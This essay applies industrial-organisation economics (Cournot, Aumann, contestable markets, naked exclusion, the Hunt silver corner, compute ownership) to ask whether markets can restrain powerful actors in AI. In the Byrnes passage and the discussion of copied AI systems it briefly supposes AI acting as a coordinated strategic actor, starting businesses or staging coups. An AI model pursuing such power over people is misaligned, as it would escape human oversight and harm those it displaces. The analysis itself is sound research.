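# Why Aggregate Equilibrium Arguments Fail to Constrain Strategic Actors in AI Safety Reasoning

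## What an equilibrium argument assumes

Aggregate equilibrium arguments start from the fact that a total or a market price stays within limits, and conclude that the harm any one actor can do stays within limits too. The actor may be a company, a state, or an artificial intelligence (AI) system with aims of its own. One common argument is that AI costs so much to build and run that there cannot soon be enough of it to do great harm. The Market Monetarist's *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years* (2026), a blog post about employment, makes a mild version of this argument, that AI needs so much capital and energy that it may well not undercut human workers. Other arguments of this kind, about larger dangers, are that high profits will attract competitors, computing power is too widely held to corner, slow industries will hold back fast ones, technological leads fade, and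 trade is more profitable than war.

### Three premises and two gaps

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some total or price has a bound. Electricity supply, for example, limits how much AI can run.
2. The actor has to take that bound as given.
3. The harm the actor can do rises and falls with the total.

It follows that the harm has a bound as well.

If all three premises hold, so does the conclusion. The usual evidence, such as figures for power stations or chip output, supports only the premise that a bound exists. The other two mostly go unstated. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), an essay on economic models of very advanced AI, makes the same criticism of the whole field, that its most important assumptions are so basic that nobody lists them.

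In the blog post, the bound is the cost of AI work and the harm is lost jobs. Suppose a rich developer sells its AI below cost for some years to win customers. Employers then pay a price the developer chose, so the bound has moved. Or suppose the bound stays where it is, but the limited quantity of AI work is all translation. Translators lose their living while total employment hardly changes. Both effects may be small over the two years the post covers, but an argument about who will hold power in twenty years can't rely on a short time span to keep them small.

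A cap on a total does not limit any one actor's share of it, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, the processing capacity (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that developers use to train and run AI. The cap of 100 holds whether a hundred actors own one unit each or one actor owns ninety. Where harm comes from outbidding or overpowering other people, an actor's share matters far more than the total. Some harms need only a fixed amount of compute, so if a dangerous piece of work takes two units, the cap does not stop anyone who has two. Scarcity can even add to an owner's power, because ninety units are more valuable when nobody can build more.

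### Price-taking and market power

An equilibrium is a state in which nobody has a reason to change what they are doing, as long as conditions stay the same. In a market, it usually means a price at which buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer. If the price is higher than that, goods go unsold and sellers cut their prices. If it is lower, some buyers go without and bid the price up.

A competitive equilibrium also requires everyone in the market to be a price-taker. Arrow's *Lectures on the Theory of Competitive Equilibrium* (2021), a reissue of lectures from 1962, defines this to mean that all agents take prices as given and that none can influence any price by transacting or refusing to transact. A wheat farmer comes close, because the world price of wheat stays the same even if she withholds her whole crop.

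The definition leaves what Arrow and Hurwicz describe as a logical gap. If everyone takes prices as given, the theory has no place for anyone's decision to change a price. Their proposed solution implies that perfect competition can prevail only at equilibrium. While a market is still adjusting, somebody is setting prices, so price-taking is a poor assumption for a fast-changing market such as the market for AI.

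Market power is the ability to move a price away from its competitive level and profit from doing so. Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out in 1838 how it varies with the number of firms. For example, suppose the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 20 to make. Price-takers would expand as long as the price stood above 20, so they would end up making 80 units and selling them at 20. A single firm would make only 40, because each extra unit lowers the price of all its other units. At 40 units it sells at 60 and earns a profit of 1,600. A forty-first unit would lower the price to 59 and the profit to 1,599.

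When there are several firms, each chooses its output based on what the others produce. A firm making *y* units while the others make *Y* earns *y*(100 − *y* − *Y*) − 20*y*, which is highest when *y* = (80 − *Y*)/2. If *n* identical firms all follow that rule, each makes 80/(*n* + 1) units and the price is 20 + 80/(*n* + 1). Osborne derives the same pattern with slightly different numbers in *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium*.

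| Firms | Output of each | Total output | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 36 | 256 |
| 79 | 1 | 79 | 21 | 1 |
| Price-takers | negligible | 80 | 20 | 0 |

In this example, the gap between price and cost always equals the output of one firm, which falls from 40 to 16 to 1. Market power shrinks with the size of the firm but never reaches zero. UC Davis' *The Cournot model of oligopoly* gives the general theorem that the price exceeds marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) for every active firm. Total output is also smallest where one firm has the most power. A low total is therefore not reassuring in itself, because a monopolist profits by restricting output.

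### Strategic firms still constrain one another

The firms in the table are strategic actors because each is large enough to affect the price and takes that into account. Their resting point is a Nash equilibrium, in which every actor's choice is the best one for it, given the others' choices. Actors in a Nash equilibrium respond to one another and know that their own choices affect the outcome, whereas people in a competitive equilibrium respond to a price.

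The four firms are still constrained. They earn 1,024 between them. If they agreed to make 10 units each, they would earn 1,600, the monopolist's profit. But any one of them could then raise its output to 25 and increase its own profit from 400 to 625, so the agreement is hard to keep. Economists have studied strategic firms since Cournot, and the field of industrial organisation mostly studies them. The objection to aggregate equilibrium arguments therefore applies only where someone assumes that an actor is a price-taker when it plainly is not, rather than to economics in general.

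Osborne also proves the result that best supports the reassuring side. Suppose that anyone can open a firm, and that average cost is lowest at some level of output, called the efficient size. Then in any Nash equilibrium, total output falls short of the competitive total by at most the efficient size. If the shortfall were larger, an outsider could open a firm of that size and still sell above cost. With the demand in the example, an efficient size of 1 unit guarantees a total output of at least 79 and a price no higher than 21. An efficient size of 40 guarantees a total of only 40, and the price could be as high as 60.

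So even fully strategic firms may do little harm to buyers if an efficient firm is small relative to its market and entry stays open. Frontier AI development, with its enormous fixed costs, looks more like the case of 40 than the case of 1. A Nash equilibrium also holds only for a particular list of players and permitted moves. Each of the four firms earns 256 but would earn 1,600 alone, so it would gain by spending anything less than 1,344 to buy the other three or shut them out.

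### What Aumann proved

Cournot's firms approach price-taking without reaching it. Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, set out the conditions under which price-taking is exactly right. He pointed out that economists assumed each trader was negligible but used models with a finite number of traders, where no trader can be negligible. His model has one trader for each point on a line between 0 and 1, each with an initial bundle of goods and preferences over bundles. A group's total holdings are an integral over its members, and changing the value at a single point does not alter an integral, so no trader acting alone can affect the market.

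Aumann then compared two possible outcomes of trade, competitive equilibrium and the core. In a competitive equilibrium, everybody has the best bundle they can afford at prices that balance supply and demand. The core is defined without prices. An allocation is in the core if no group of traders could all do better by withdrawing and trading only among themselves. Every competitive equilibrium is in the core, but in a market with few traders the core usually contains other outcomes too, some of which favour whoever bargains hardest. Aumann proved that with a continuum of traders, each of them negligible, the core contains only competitive equilibria. In such a market, neither hard bargaining nor banding together gets anyone more than they would have got at market prices.

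Aumann stressed that the theorem is false for any finite number of traders, and he gave General Motors as an example of a trader to which his results do not apply. He thought a market with a few such large traders calls for a mixed model, in which some traders are points on the line and others are atoms, meaning single traders with positive weight.

Two features of the model matter as much as the number of traders. First, a group that withdraws can use only the goods its members already own, so the model excludes theft and changes in property law. Second, the theorem holds for almost any starting distribution. If a tenth of the traders begin with nearly everything, they will also have nearly everything at the end, and the outcome is still a perfect competitive equilibrium.

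The result can hold even with large traders. According to *Oligopoly in Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (Shitovitz, 1973), if two giants are of the same type, with the same tastes and the same mix of goods, the core is again exactly the competitive outcome. HET Website's *Atoms Revisited* explains why with two hotels of equal quality, one with a hundred rooms and one with three. The large hotel charges $100 and the small one $50. The small hotel can drop its three guests and offer their rooms at $70 to three of the large hotel's guests. The small hotel and its three new guests all gain, so the original arrangement is not in the core, and the large hotel can keep its guests only by charging the competitive price.

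In practice, the large hotel would let the empty rooms to the three guests its rival had just turned away. The definition of the core ignores that response, an aspect of the theory that HET Website calls "rather ridiculous". Codognato and Gabszewicz show that this assumption matters, because the outcome may differ from the competitive one when the giants instead choose how much to sell, as Cournot's firms do. Shitovitz's paper also shows that, in the core of a market with giants, a small trader never ends up with goods worth more than those they brought, and may end up with goods worth less unless certain conditions hold.

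A group of traders counts as one large trader if it makes decisions as a unit. The HET Website discusses interpreting an atom as a syndicate, a crowd of small traders who leave all their choices to one representative. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* raises this issue for AI, because market models assume that the players can be counted, but developers may be able to copy, merge or split AI systems at will. A million copies that follow one plan act as one large trader, however little each copy buys or sells.

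### The Lucas critique

Defenders of an aggregate limit often appeal to the record instead of to theory. They point out that computing prices have fallen for decades and that rivals have always caught up. Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) is the classic warning about such arguments. Governments at the time tested new policies on statistical models that economists had fitted to past data, and treated the fitted coefficients as constants. But the coefficients summarised how people made decisions, and people decide in light of the policy they expect, so the coefficients change when the policy does.

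His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of inflation to go with low unemployment and high output. In Lucas's model, sellers see the price in their own market but not the general price level. When all prices rise unexpectedly, sellers mistake part of the rise for stronger demand for their own goods and produce more. If output exceeds its trend by half of any unexpected inflation, and everyone expects 2%, then a year of 4% inflation lifts output 1% above trend. A statistician with data from several such years would find a steady trade-off. But if the government makes 4% the norm, people come to expect it and output returns to trend.

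Lucas limited his own claim. He thought the existing models were good at short-term forecasting and said his argument only occasionally mattered for such forecasts. The models could also underestimate a policy's effect. He calculated that the stimulus from an investment tax credit might well be several times greater than earlier estimates. He also held that economists could forecast how people would respond to a new policy if it was a settled and well-understood rule.

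For AI, this means that a trend in chip prices may be a fair guide to next year but a weak guide to what happens once a government or company sets out to break the trend. This argument goes a step beyond Lucas, whose sellers are all small and adjust to a change made by the state. A strategic actor may cause the change, and may have studied the regularity everyone else relies on.

### The quarrel over economists' training

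In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (August 2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes blames the teaching of economics for false reassurance about artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means AI that can do on its own what ambitious adults do, such as founding and running companies.

- Economists sort the world into labour and capital. They file AGI under capital, next to injection-moulding machines, although it would behave more like a population of people.
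- They expect markets to settle. Yet more workers tend to find more work to do, and goods tend to get cheaper as firms make more of them. AGI would have both properties, so growth in its numbers would feed further growth.
- They treat the growth of gross domestic product as a measure of change, when a cheap new technology can transform the world without raising it much.
- They teach that trade beats isolation, and forget that killing people and taking their things sometimes beats both.

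Some economists agreed. One professor replied that colleagues typically assume, without saying so, that AI will always remain a tool that people use. The most careful dissent came from a reader who thought the principles were sound and that the two camps disagreed mainly about what AI will be capable of. This reader argued that a market can clear at every moment while supply, demand and price all change, and that economists know such moving equilibria well. The reader added that shortages of chips and electricity could slow the loop, and that economists leave out AI that starts businesses or stages coups because they do not expect AI to be able or inclined to do so. Another reply mentioned a growing group of economists who already study transformative AI.

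The dissenter is right about what equilibrium means. Byrnes has described a market whose equilibrium moves very fast, and how fast depends on the scarce inputs. One of his examples also supports the reading that capabilities are the crux. He criticises the economist Daron Acemoglu for assuming, without discussion, that ten years will bring no techniques that go far beyond today's language models. Byrnes answered that his complaint was about economists to whom the possibility of AGI does not occur, and that he had no quarrel with people who expect AGI late and say so.

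Neither side says much about price-taking, which is a separate question. Byrnes's growth loop needs no strategic actor, since a million small owners of AGI would also start it. Only his last complaint, about force, concerns an actor that steps outside the market's limits. An economist could also expect extremely capable AI and still write a model in which every owner of it takes prices as given. In a comment on *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, a reader proposed market power as another neglected assumption and predicted that AI would concentrate it more than earlier technologies did, especially in hardware.

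### Supply, rules and chokepoints

An actor can move a bound in three ways, the most direct of which is to change supply. Cournot's monopolist raises the price from 20 to 60 by making 40 units instead of 80, and a buyer with enough money can get a similar effect by taking an input off the market. An actor can also increase supply. When the dissenting reader raised shortages of chips, Byrnes replied that people or AGIs would redesign a profitable product to work around whatever component was scarce. An actor that can do this is not subject to a ceiling that still applies to everyone else.

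Strategic actors can also change the rules. Aumann's traders cannot take one another's goods, and Cournot's firms cannot award themselves a licence, because the models treat the law as fixed. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* points out that a property right is often a row in a database that a state or a company runs, and that its enforcement ultimately rests on the state's monopoly of violence. Assuming stable property therefore means assuming something about government. A firm can change who may compete by shaping the regulations it must obey, which economists call regulatory capture, and a state can do so by decree.

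The last route is a chokepoint, a stage in a supply chain that others must pass through and that few actors control. Suppose that in the market with seventy-nine firms, where the price was 21, every unit now needs a component from one owner, who can supply it at no cost. The owner's most profitable fee is 40 per unit, which raises each firm's unit cost from 20 to 60. Total output falls from 79 to 39.5, and the price rises to 60.5, slightly above the price under a single monopolist, even though seventy-nine firms still compete in the final market.

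The owner's power depends on what a substitute component would cost the firms. If they could get one for 5 per unit, the owner could charge no more than 5, and the price would drop back to about 26.

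## The argument that high profits attract competitors

The owner of the component in the last example charges 40 for something that costs nothing to supply. Other firms would notice, and some would try to make their own. Much of the confidence that markets will restrain AI companies rests on this reasoning. If one developer charges far more than its costs, other companies can profit by building a rival system and taking its customers.

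The argument works only if outsiders can start up on roughly the same terms as the firm already in the market, called the incumbent, and the incumbent cannot profitably shut them out. Economists have a strong theoretical result about each condition.

### Contestable markets

The result about easy entry comes from *Contestable Markets*, Baumol's (1982) presidential address to the American Economic Association. He called a market contestable if entry is free and exit costs nothing. Entry can be expensive and still count as free, provided that a newcomer can use the same techniques as the incumbent, buyers think its product is just as good, and the newcomer can judge its prospects by the prices the incumbent charged before it arrived. Exit costs nothing if a firm can leave and recover whatever it spent on getting in, apart from ordinary wear on its equipment.

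Such a market is open to what Baumol calls hit-and-run entry. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 20 to make, but that production also requires a plant costing 700 a year. A firm safe from competition would charge 60, sell 40 units and earn 900 after paying for the plant. But an entrant could rent a plant, charge 59 and earn almost as much until the incumbent cut its price, then return the plant and keep the profit. The incumbent can prevent this only by charging 30, at which price it sells 70 units and just covers its costs, so it earns no monopoly profit even though it is the only seller.

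The threat of entry also discourages waste, because an outsider can undercut any firm whose costs are higher than they need to be. Baumol proved that when two or more firms sell the same product, the price must fall to marginal cost. Otherwise, an entrant could match one seller's output, take a few extra customers from the other, and profit on those as well. He concluded that high concentration and a long absence of new firms may be signs of virtue. On that view, the small number of companies that can train the most capable AI systems is no evidence that they overcharge. Entrants also benefit when demand keeps rising and large plants cost less per unit than small ones. No set of prices can then protect even the most efficient incumbent forever, because a later entrant can build at full size from the start.

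Baumol offered perfect contestability as a benchmark and said that real markets rarely, if ever, meet it. Suppose that the entrant in the example would have to pay for its plant even if it left the market, and that the incumbent can change its price overnight. After entry, the two firms would undercut each other until the price reached 20, and the entrant would lose 700 a year. The entrant can foresee this, so it stays out, and the incumbent keeps charging 60. AI developers can avoid some costs by handing back rented chips, but they cannot recover the money they spent on a training run that produced a second-best model.

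Even a perfectly contestable market limits only prices and profits. At a price of 30, one firm still supplies every customer. If its owner wanted influence over those customers more than money, there would be no excess profit to attract competitors.

### The single monopoly profit

An incumbent that cannot rely on sunk costs to keep rivals away might instead pay its customers to sign contracts promising to buy from nobody else. Scholars associated with the University of Chicago argued that this would never be worth the money. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) traces the argument to a 1956 article by Aaron Director and Edward Levi, which Richard Posner and Robert Bork took further in the 1970s. It is one of several that economists call single monopoly profit arguments. A monopolist has only one profit to take from its customers, so it has to pay them for anything more,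 including a promise of exclusivity.

In the market without the fixed cost of a plant, the monopolist earns 1,600 by charging 60 instead of 20. Its customers lose 2,400. They pay 40 extra on each of the 40 units they still buy, which comes to 1,600, and they go without another 40 units that were worth an average of 20 more to them than the competitive price, which comes to 800. The monopolist would therefore have to pay customers 2,400 to give up the prospect of a competitor, more than the 1,600 it would protect. Posner and Bork concluded that firms must have some other reason for signing exclusive contracts, such as efficiency, and that antitrust law should ignore these contracts.

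The argument deserves more respect than those that treat everyone as a price-taker, because it treats the monopolist as a fully strategic actor. The monopolist could change its customers' options, but it has calculated that doing so would cost too much.

### Ten buyers and an entrant

The argument's weak point is its assumption that an entrant can survive on a single customer. If it can, any buyer who refuses to sign an exclusive contract lets the competitor enter, so every buyer demands full compensation for signing. Rasmusen and colleagues assume instead that a firm needs a minimum volume of sales to get its costs down.

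In a hypothetical market with ten identical buyers, monopoly costs each buyer 9 and earns the incumbent 6 per buyer. An entrant can cover its costs only if at least six buyers are free to deal with it. It would share those six with the incumbent, so it may need to serve no more than three, and the market has room for two equally efficient firms.

Paying all ten buyers to sign would cost the incumbent 90 for a gain of 60, which is unprofitable, as in the Chicago argument. But the incumbent needs only five signatures, which cost 45. The other five buyers are too few to support an entrant, so no competitor enters and the incumbent collects its 60 from all ten, for a net gain of 15. The five who signed are no worse off than they would be under competition, while the other five lose 9 each without compensation. The Chicago calculation includes every buyer's loss in the incumbent's costs, but the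 incumbent has to compensate only the buyers whose signatures it needs.

Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston, who reworked the model in 2000, stressed that the incumbent's strategy depends heavily on being free to treat identical buyers differently. An incumbent that has to make everyone the same offer cannot pay only five of the ten buyers. Offering 9 to all ten could cost it 90, and buyers who act together would refuse less than 9 each.

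But buyers often cannot act together. A buyer who expects five others to sign expects no entrant whether or not she signs, so she loses nothing by signing and will do it for a token payment. All ten may sign for this reason, although each would be better off if they all refused.

The incumbent can also approach the buyers one at a time and in public. If the first five refuse, it will pay 9 to each of the last five, because spending 45 in total secures a profit of 60. The first buyer can foresee that her refusal will not bring in a competitor, so she signs for almost nothing. The buyers after her do the same until the incumbent has its five signatures.

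Rasmusen and colleagues give a more extreme case. There are 100 buyers, the incumbent must sign 90 of them, and monopoly costs each buyer 14 and earns the incumbent 10 per buyer. Fully compensating 90 buyers would cost 1,260, more than the total profit of 1,000, yet all the buyers sign for nothing. The incumbent could afford to pay the first 70 in full, for 980. Having spent that, it would still gain by paying another 280 for the last 20 signatures it needs, because they would secure a profit of 300 from the 30 buyers who had not yet signed. Every buyer can see that the incumbent would go on to sign the rest, so no single refusal would change the outcome and no buyer can demand payment.

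This result depends on bargaining power, since the incumbent in the model makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. If buyers could haggle, one whose signature was decisive might demand the entire monopoly profit for it. Buyers who can talk to one another may also agree to refuse. Landeo and Spier (2009), also titled *Naked Exclusion*, tested this in the laboratory. When sellers had to make equal offers, communication among buyers made exclusion less likely and led sellers to offer more. Sellers facing buyers who could communicate excluded rivals more often if they could offer different buyers different terms. Another experiment, *Naked Exclusion in the Lab* (2014), found that sellers who approached buyers in sequence excluded rivals significantly more often than sellers who approached them all at once. Laboratory games are much simpler than real purchasing, but people in them do respond to the conditions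 the theory identifies.

American courts have ruled on conduct of this sort. The Lorain Journal, a newspaper, refused advertisements from businesses that also dealt with its rival. A court found that United Shoe Machinery's lease terms kept customers from leasing other companies' machines.

Exclusive contracts can also be harmless or even useful. Gratz and Reisinger (2011), in *Can Naked Exclusion Be Procompetitive*, describe a market in which these contracts lower consumer prices. They also point out that the Chicago argument assumes that buyers do not compete with one another. If competition would force a shop to pass on any saving to its customers, the shop loses little by giving up a cheaper supplier, so it may sign in return for a very small payment.

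### Raising rivals' costs

An incumbent can raise its rivals' production costs without restricting its customers. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. The large firm loses money faster than its rivals because it sells more, and it can only hope for higher profits later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit as soon as they cut output, even if they never leave the market, and its customers don't get the temporary low prices that predatory pricing brings.

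A firm can profit from raising its rivals' costs even when its own costs also rise. Suppose an industry-wide wage agreement adds 4 to the unit cost of many small, labour-intensive firms and 1 to the unit cost of one large firm that relies on machines. The small firms produce less, so the market price rises. If it rises by 3, the large firm earns 2 more on every unit and the small firms earn 1 less. Salop and Scheffman's general condition is that, at the large firm's existing output, the price it can get must rise by more than its average cost. They took the wage example from Oliver Williamson, who had analysed an agreement of this kind in the *Pennington* case.

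How far the price rises depends on how buyers and small firms respond. Let *m* be the large firm's share of the market, and suppose that when the price rises by 1%, buyers cut their purchases by *e*% and the small firms expand by *s*%. If the large firm's output is unchanged, the price rises by the small firms' cost increase divided by 1 + *e*/(*s*(1 − *m*)). If the large firm has half the market and *s* is six times *e*, the divisor is 4/3, which gives the rise of 3. If buyers were twice as responsive as the small firms, the divisor would be 5, the price would rise by only 0.8, and the large firm would lose from the agreement. The strategy therefore works best for products that buyers find hard to do without.

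Exclusive deals with distributors can have the same effect, as can product standards that are cheap for one firm to meet and expensive for the rest. Salop and Scheffman also mention advertising and research races, where rivals have to match the leader's spending but get less for their money. A research race is the closest of these to AI. A developer with unusually cheap compute may gain by raising what everyone must spend to keep pace.

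The most direct way for a company to keep competitors out is to deny them inputs. *Exclusion and Antitrust* describes the case of Alcoa, the American aluminium company, which allegedly contracted with electric utilities in 1914 to withhold power from rival producers. Alcoa paid these utilities to refuse to supply others, but bought no electricity from them itself.

However, a utility that turns away a customer wants compensation. Rasmusen and colleagues raise this as a difficulty for the whole approach, because the suppliers give up profit that goes to the excluding firm. If they understand what their refusal is worth, they can ask for most of the gain. A firm can avoid that negotiation by buying up the input on the open market, as long as new supply does not arrive faster than it can buy.

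### The Hunt brothers and silver

In 1979 Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, two heirs to a Texas oil fortune, began buying enough silver to test this condition. Their family had bought about 50 million ounces in the early 1970s. The price then rose above $6 an ounce, but fell when Mexico sold 55 million ounces.

This time they accumulated much more silver. According to *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982), a staff report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the brothers and a Bermuda company linked to them controlled about 123 million ounces at the end of July 1979 and 195 million by the new year, around 15% of estimated world stocks.

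| Date | Price per ounce | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 1979 | Under $10 | The main buying campaign begins |
| 31 December 1979 | $34.45 | Holdings reach 195 million ounces |
| 17 January 1980 | Over $50 | Peak |
| 22 January 1980 | $34.00 | Price falls about $10 in a day, after the main New York exchange bars new positions |
| 10 March 1980 | $29.75 | Decline resumes after six weeks above $31 |
| 27 March 1980 | $10.80 | Low point, a day after the Hunts stop paying their brokers |

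About half of the holding consisted of futures contracts, which oblige a seller to deliver silver in a given month at an agreed price. Most futures traders never handle any metal, because they cancel their contracts with an opposite trade before delivery is due. In what traders call a corner, a buyer insists on delivery while also owning most of the available metal, so the sellers must either buy silver from him or pay him to release them from their contracts.

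The Hunts were in a strong position to carry one out. Berkovitz (2010), in *Speculative Position Limits and Metals*, testified as general counsel of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator. At the end of 1979, he said, the Hunts and one other group owned more than half of the deliverable silver in the vaults licensed by Comex, the main New York metals exchange. Their contracts for delivery in March 1980 alone came to 122% of the silver in those vaults.

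Rising prices helped pay for the position. A buyer of futures puts down only a deposit and receives cash whenever the price goes up. At that time, the deposit was at most $30,000 on a contract for more than $170,000 worth of silver. By the SEC's figures, each one-dollar rise in the silver price at the start of 1980 brought the brothers and the Bermuda company nearly $97 million.

The high price did attract new supply. Reason's *What Went Down When Silver Went Up* describes crowds bringing coins, tea services and baby spoons to dealers. The Silver Institute, an industry association, reports that recycling rose from 152 million ounces in 1978 to 302 million in 1980. But refiners sometimes had backlogs of six to twelve months, and mines produced slightly less in 1980 than in 1978, partly because of strikes. The extra mine output that the high price encouraged did not appear until the mid-1980s.

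The exchanges moved faster. In October 1979 the Chicago Board of Trade limited each trader to 600 silver contracts. On 7 January 1980 Comex set its own limit at 2,000, partly because, it said, deliverable supply had not yet responded to the price. The Hunt brothers and the Bermuda company then held about 20,000 contracts across the two exchanges. On 21 January Comex banned all silver futures trades except those that closed an existing position, so the Hunts could not buy any more there. Chicago imposed a similar rule the next morning. In February Comex doubled the deposit on positions as large as theirs, to $60,000 a contract.

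Once the price fell, the Hunts had to pay out cash every day instead of receiving it. They had also agreed in January to buy 28.5 million ounces from a subsidiary of Engelhard Minerals & Chemicals for $1.04 billion, with $434 million due on 31 March. Their silver-related borrowing rose from $522 million in mid-January to $1.4 billion in late March, and several banks refused to lend them more. On 26 March they told their brokers they had stopped paying. A $1.1 billion loan, arranged through the family's oil company, later helped them settle their silver debts.

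People disputed whether the Hunts meant to corner the market. In 1985, the CFTC filed a complaint alleging that their holdings had played a significant role in driving the price to $50. The brothers called the charges baseless, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Hunt Brothers Accused of Manipulating Silver Futures in ’79 and ’80*. The Hunts and others accused the exchanges' governors of changing the rules out of self-interest. Some governors or their employers had sold silver futures and faced heavy cash demands as the price rose. The SEC notes that a CFTC review found no evidence proving a conflict of interest.

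The corner's failure supports the view that a market is hard to hold against everyone else in it, but competing suppliers were not the only cause. Recycled silver and falling industrial demand pushed the price down in the same weeks as the rule changes, so nobody can say how long the Hunts would have lasted under the old rules. The price fell by $10 the day after Comex stopped new buying, years before the extra mine output appeared.

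The Hunts were also vulnerable in ways that another buyer might not be. They owed money to brokers and banks that could demand it at short notice, and they could take their profit only by selling the silver, which would have lowered its price. A company that buys up an input to use it and to keep it from rivals does not have to sell it to benefit.

### When exclusion works and when entry wins

The contract models and the silver episode point to much the same conditions.

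| | Exclusion tends to work | Entry tends to win |
|---|---|---|
| Sales an entrant needs | A large part of the market | One or two customers |
| Money spent on entering | Lost if the venture fails | Mostly recoverable |
| New supply of a key input | Takes years | Comes out of existing stocks |
| Buyers | Scattered, and approached separately | Able to agree on a common answer |
| Incumbent's finances | Its own money | Loans that can fall due at any time |
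| Rule-makers | Leave the incumbent alone | Step in against it |

In the ten-buyer example, the incumbent's ability to exclude an entrant depends on how many free buyers the entrant needs. If it needs five or more, the incumbent can pay the full price of 9 for each signature it requires and still make a profit. If the entrant needs only two, the incumbent has to sign nine buyers. That would cost 81 at the full price, so the incumbent has to rely on buyers accepting less because each expects the others to sign. If the entrant needs only one, the Chicago argument holds exactly.

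Frontier AI is closer to the first case because its fixed costs are high. The supply of advanced chips and memory also takes a long time to expand. Products that small companies build on other people's models are closer to the last case, because a team of ten can support itself with a few customers. For those products, the argument that high profits attract competitors is a good guide.

A firm that already has the customers can also exclude rivals more easily. Rasmusen and colleagues observe that a newcomer could in theory use the same contracts to drive out established firms, but an incumbent knows which buyers to approach. It can choose the order of its offers and set deadlines too short for buyers to confer. The offer itself may convince buyers that the others will sign, since the incumbent would gain nothing from a scheme it expected to fail.

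Buyers can prevent exclusion if they organise. The ten buyers would lose 90 in total from exclusion, while the incumbent would gain only 60, so together they can outbid it. If six of them promised an entrant, before it invested, that they would stay free to buy from it, that would be enough for it to enter. A few governments and large companies that buy AI services could plausibly make such an agreement, but millions of individual subscribers would find it very hard.

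## The argument that computing power is too widely held to corner

Compute is an obvious target for a company that wants to copy the Hunts and buy up something its rivals need, because nobody can train or run advanced AI without it. The usual reassurance is that compute is far harder to corner than silver, because many companies own it and the supply grows fast. The largest buyers design some of their own chips, so they do not depend on a single supplier. No AI developer has most of the world's compute.

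The growth in supply is the strongest of these points. The output of silver mines hardly changed while the Hunts were buying, but the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. A company that bought every AI chip on earth at the start of that year and then stopped buying would have owned only about a third of the total by the end. To keep half of a stock that triples every year, it would have to buy half of all new chips, and the world's spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year.

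One private buyer therefore looks very unlikely to corner the compute market outright while supply keeps growing at this rate. But a company can keep rivals from getting the compute they need without owning most of it. Controlling one scarce component or having first claim on next year's output may be enough.

### Concentration, scarcity and foreclosure

Compute is concentrated if a few companies own most of it. It is scarce if buyers want more than sellers can supply. Foreclosure means denying rivals access to inputs or customers they need to compete.

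Scarcity, concentration and refusal to serve a competitor can each occur without the other two. Wheat is scarce after a bad harvest, even though thousands of farmers grow it. A town with only two petrol stations has a concentrated market, but the stations may have plenty of petrol for everyone. A mill owner may refuse to grind a competitor's grain even though the mill stands idle half the week and the county has other mills.

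Concentration, scarcity and foreclosure also require different evidence. Ownership figures measure concentration, while rising prices and waiting lists are signs of scarcity. Establishing foreclosure requires finding a refusal, an exclusive contract or a purchase that makes sense only because it hurts a rival. Prices can rise without anyone hoarding computing power, and a newcomer may be unable to buy it even when it has many owners.

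### Who owns the chips

Most AI chips belong to hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large fleets of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone had about a quarter and Meta about a tenth.

Epoch AI gets these figures by estimating how many AI chips each manufacturer has sold, then dividing them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It converts each chip into an equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia processor, based on operations per second. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100s.

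The method has some weaknesses. Peak speed is only a rough guide to how useful a chip is for a given job. The estimates leave out smuggled chips and put a significant minority of the total in a category called "Other". A chip also counts from the time its maker records the sale, which can be months before anyone switches it on. None of this is likely to overturn the finding that five companies own most of the stock.

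Ownership is concentrated, with the hyperscalers holding 71%, but it is well short of a monopoly. In the Cournot market of the earlier examples, five equal firms would charge about 33 for something that costs 20 to make. The hyperscalers should have less power over price than those firms, since other companies own the remaining 29%.

Who owns the hardware matters most to developers that rent it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Epoch AI counts rented compute as the owner's. Some owners also compete with the developers that rent from them. Google supplies compute to Anthropic while its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, builds rival models. If Google wanted to hold Anthropic back, it could refuse to renew a contract.

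So far, the owners of computing power have chosen to rent it out rather than withhold it. In April 2026 Anthropic signed agreements with both Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts of capacity (developers often measure data centres by the electricity they draw). xAI, another developer, agreed to rent to Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A company intent on denying computing power to its competitors would hardly rent its own data centre to one of them. But each such deal makes the renter more dependent, and a refusal in five years would harm it more than a refusal today.

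### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, whether or not they owned it. The figures cover research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | Compute in use (millions of H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
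| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which SpaceX has bought. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders do not know how their parent companies divide compute between the labs and other work, such as choosing which ads to show.

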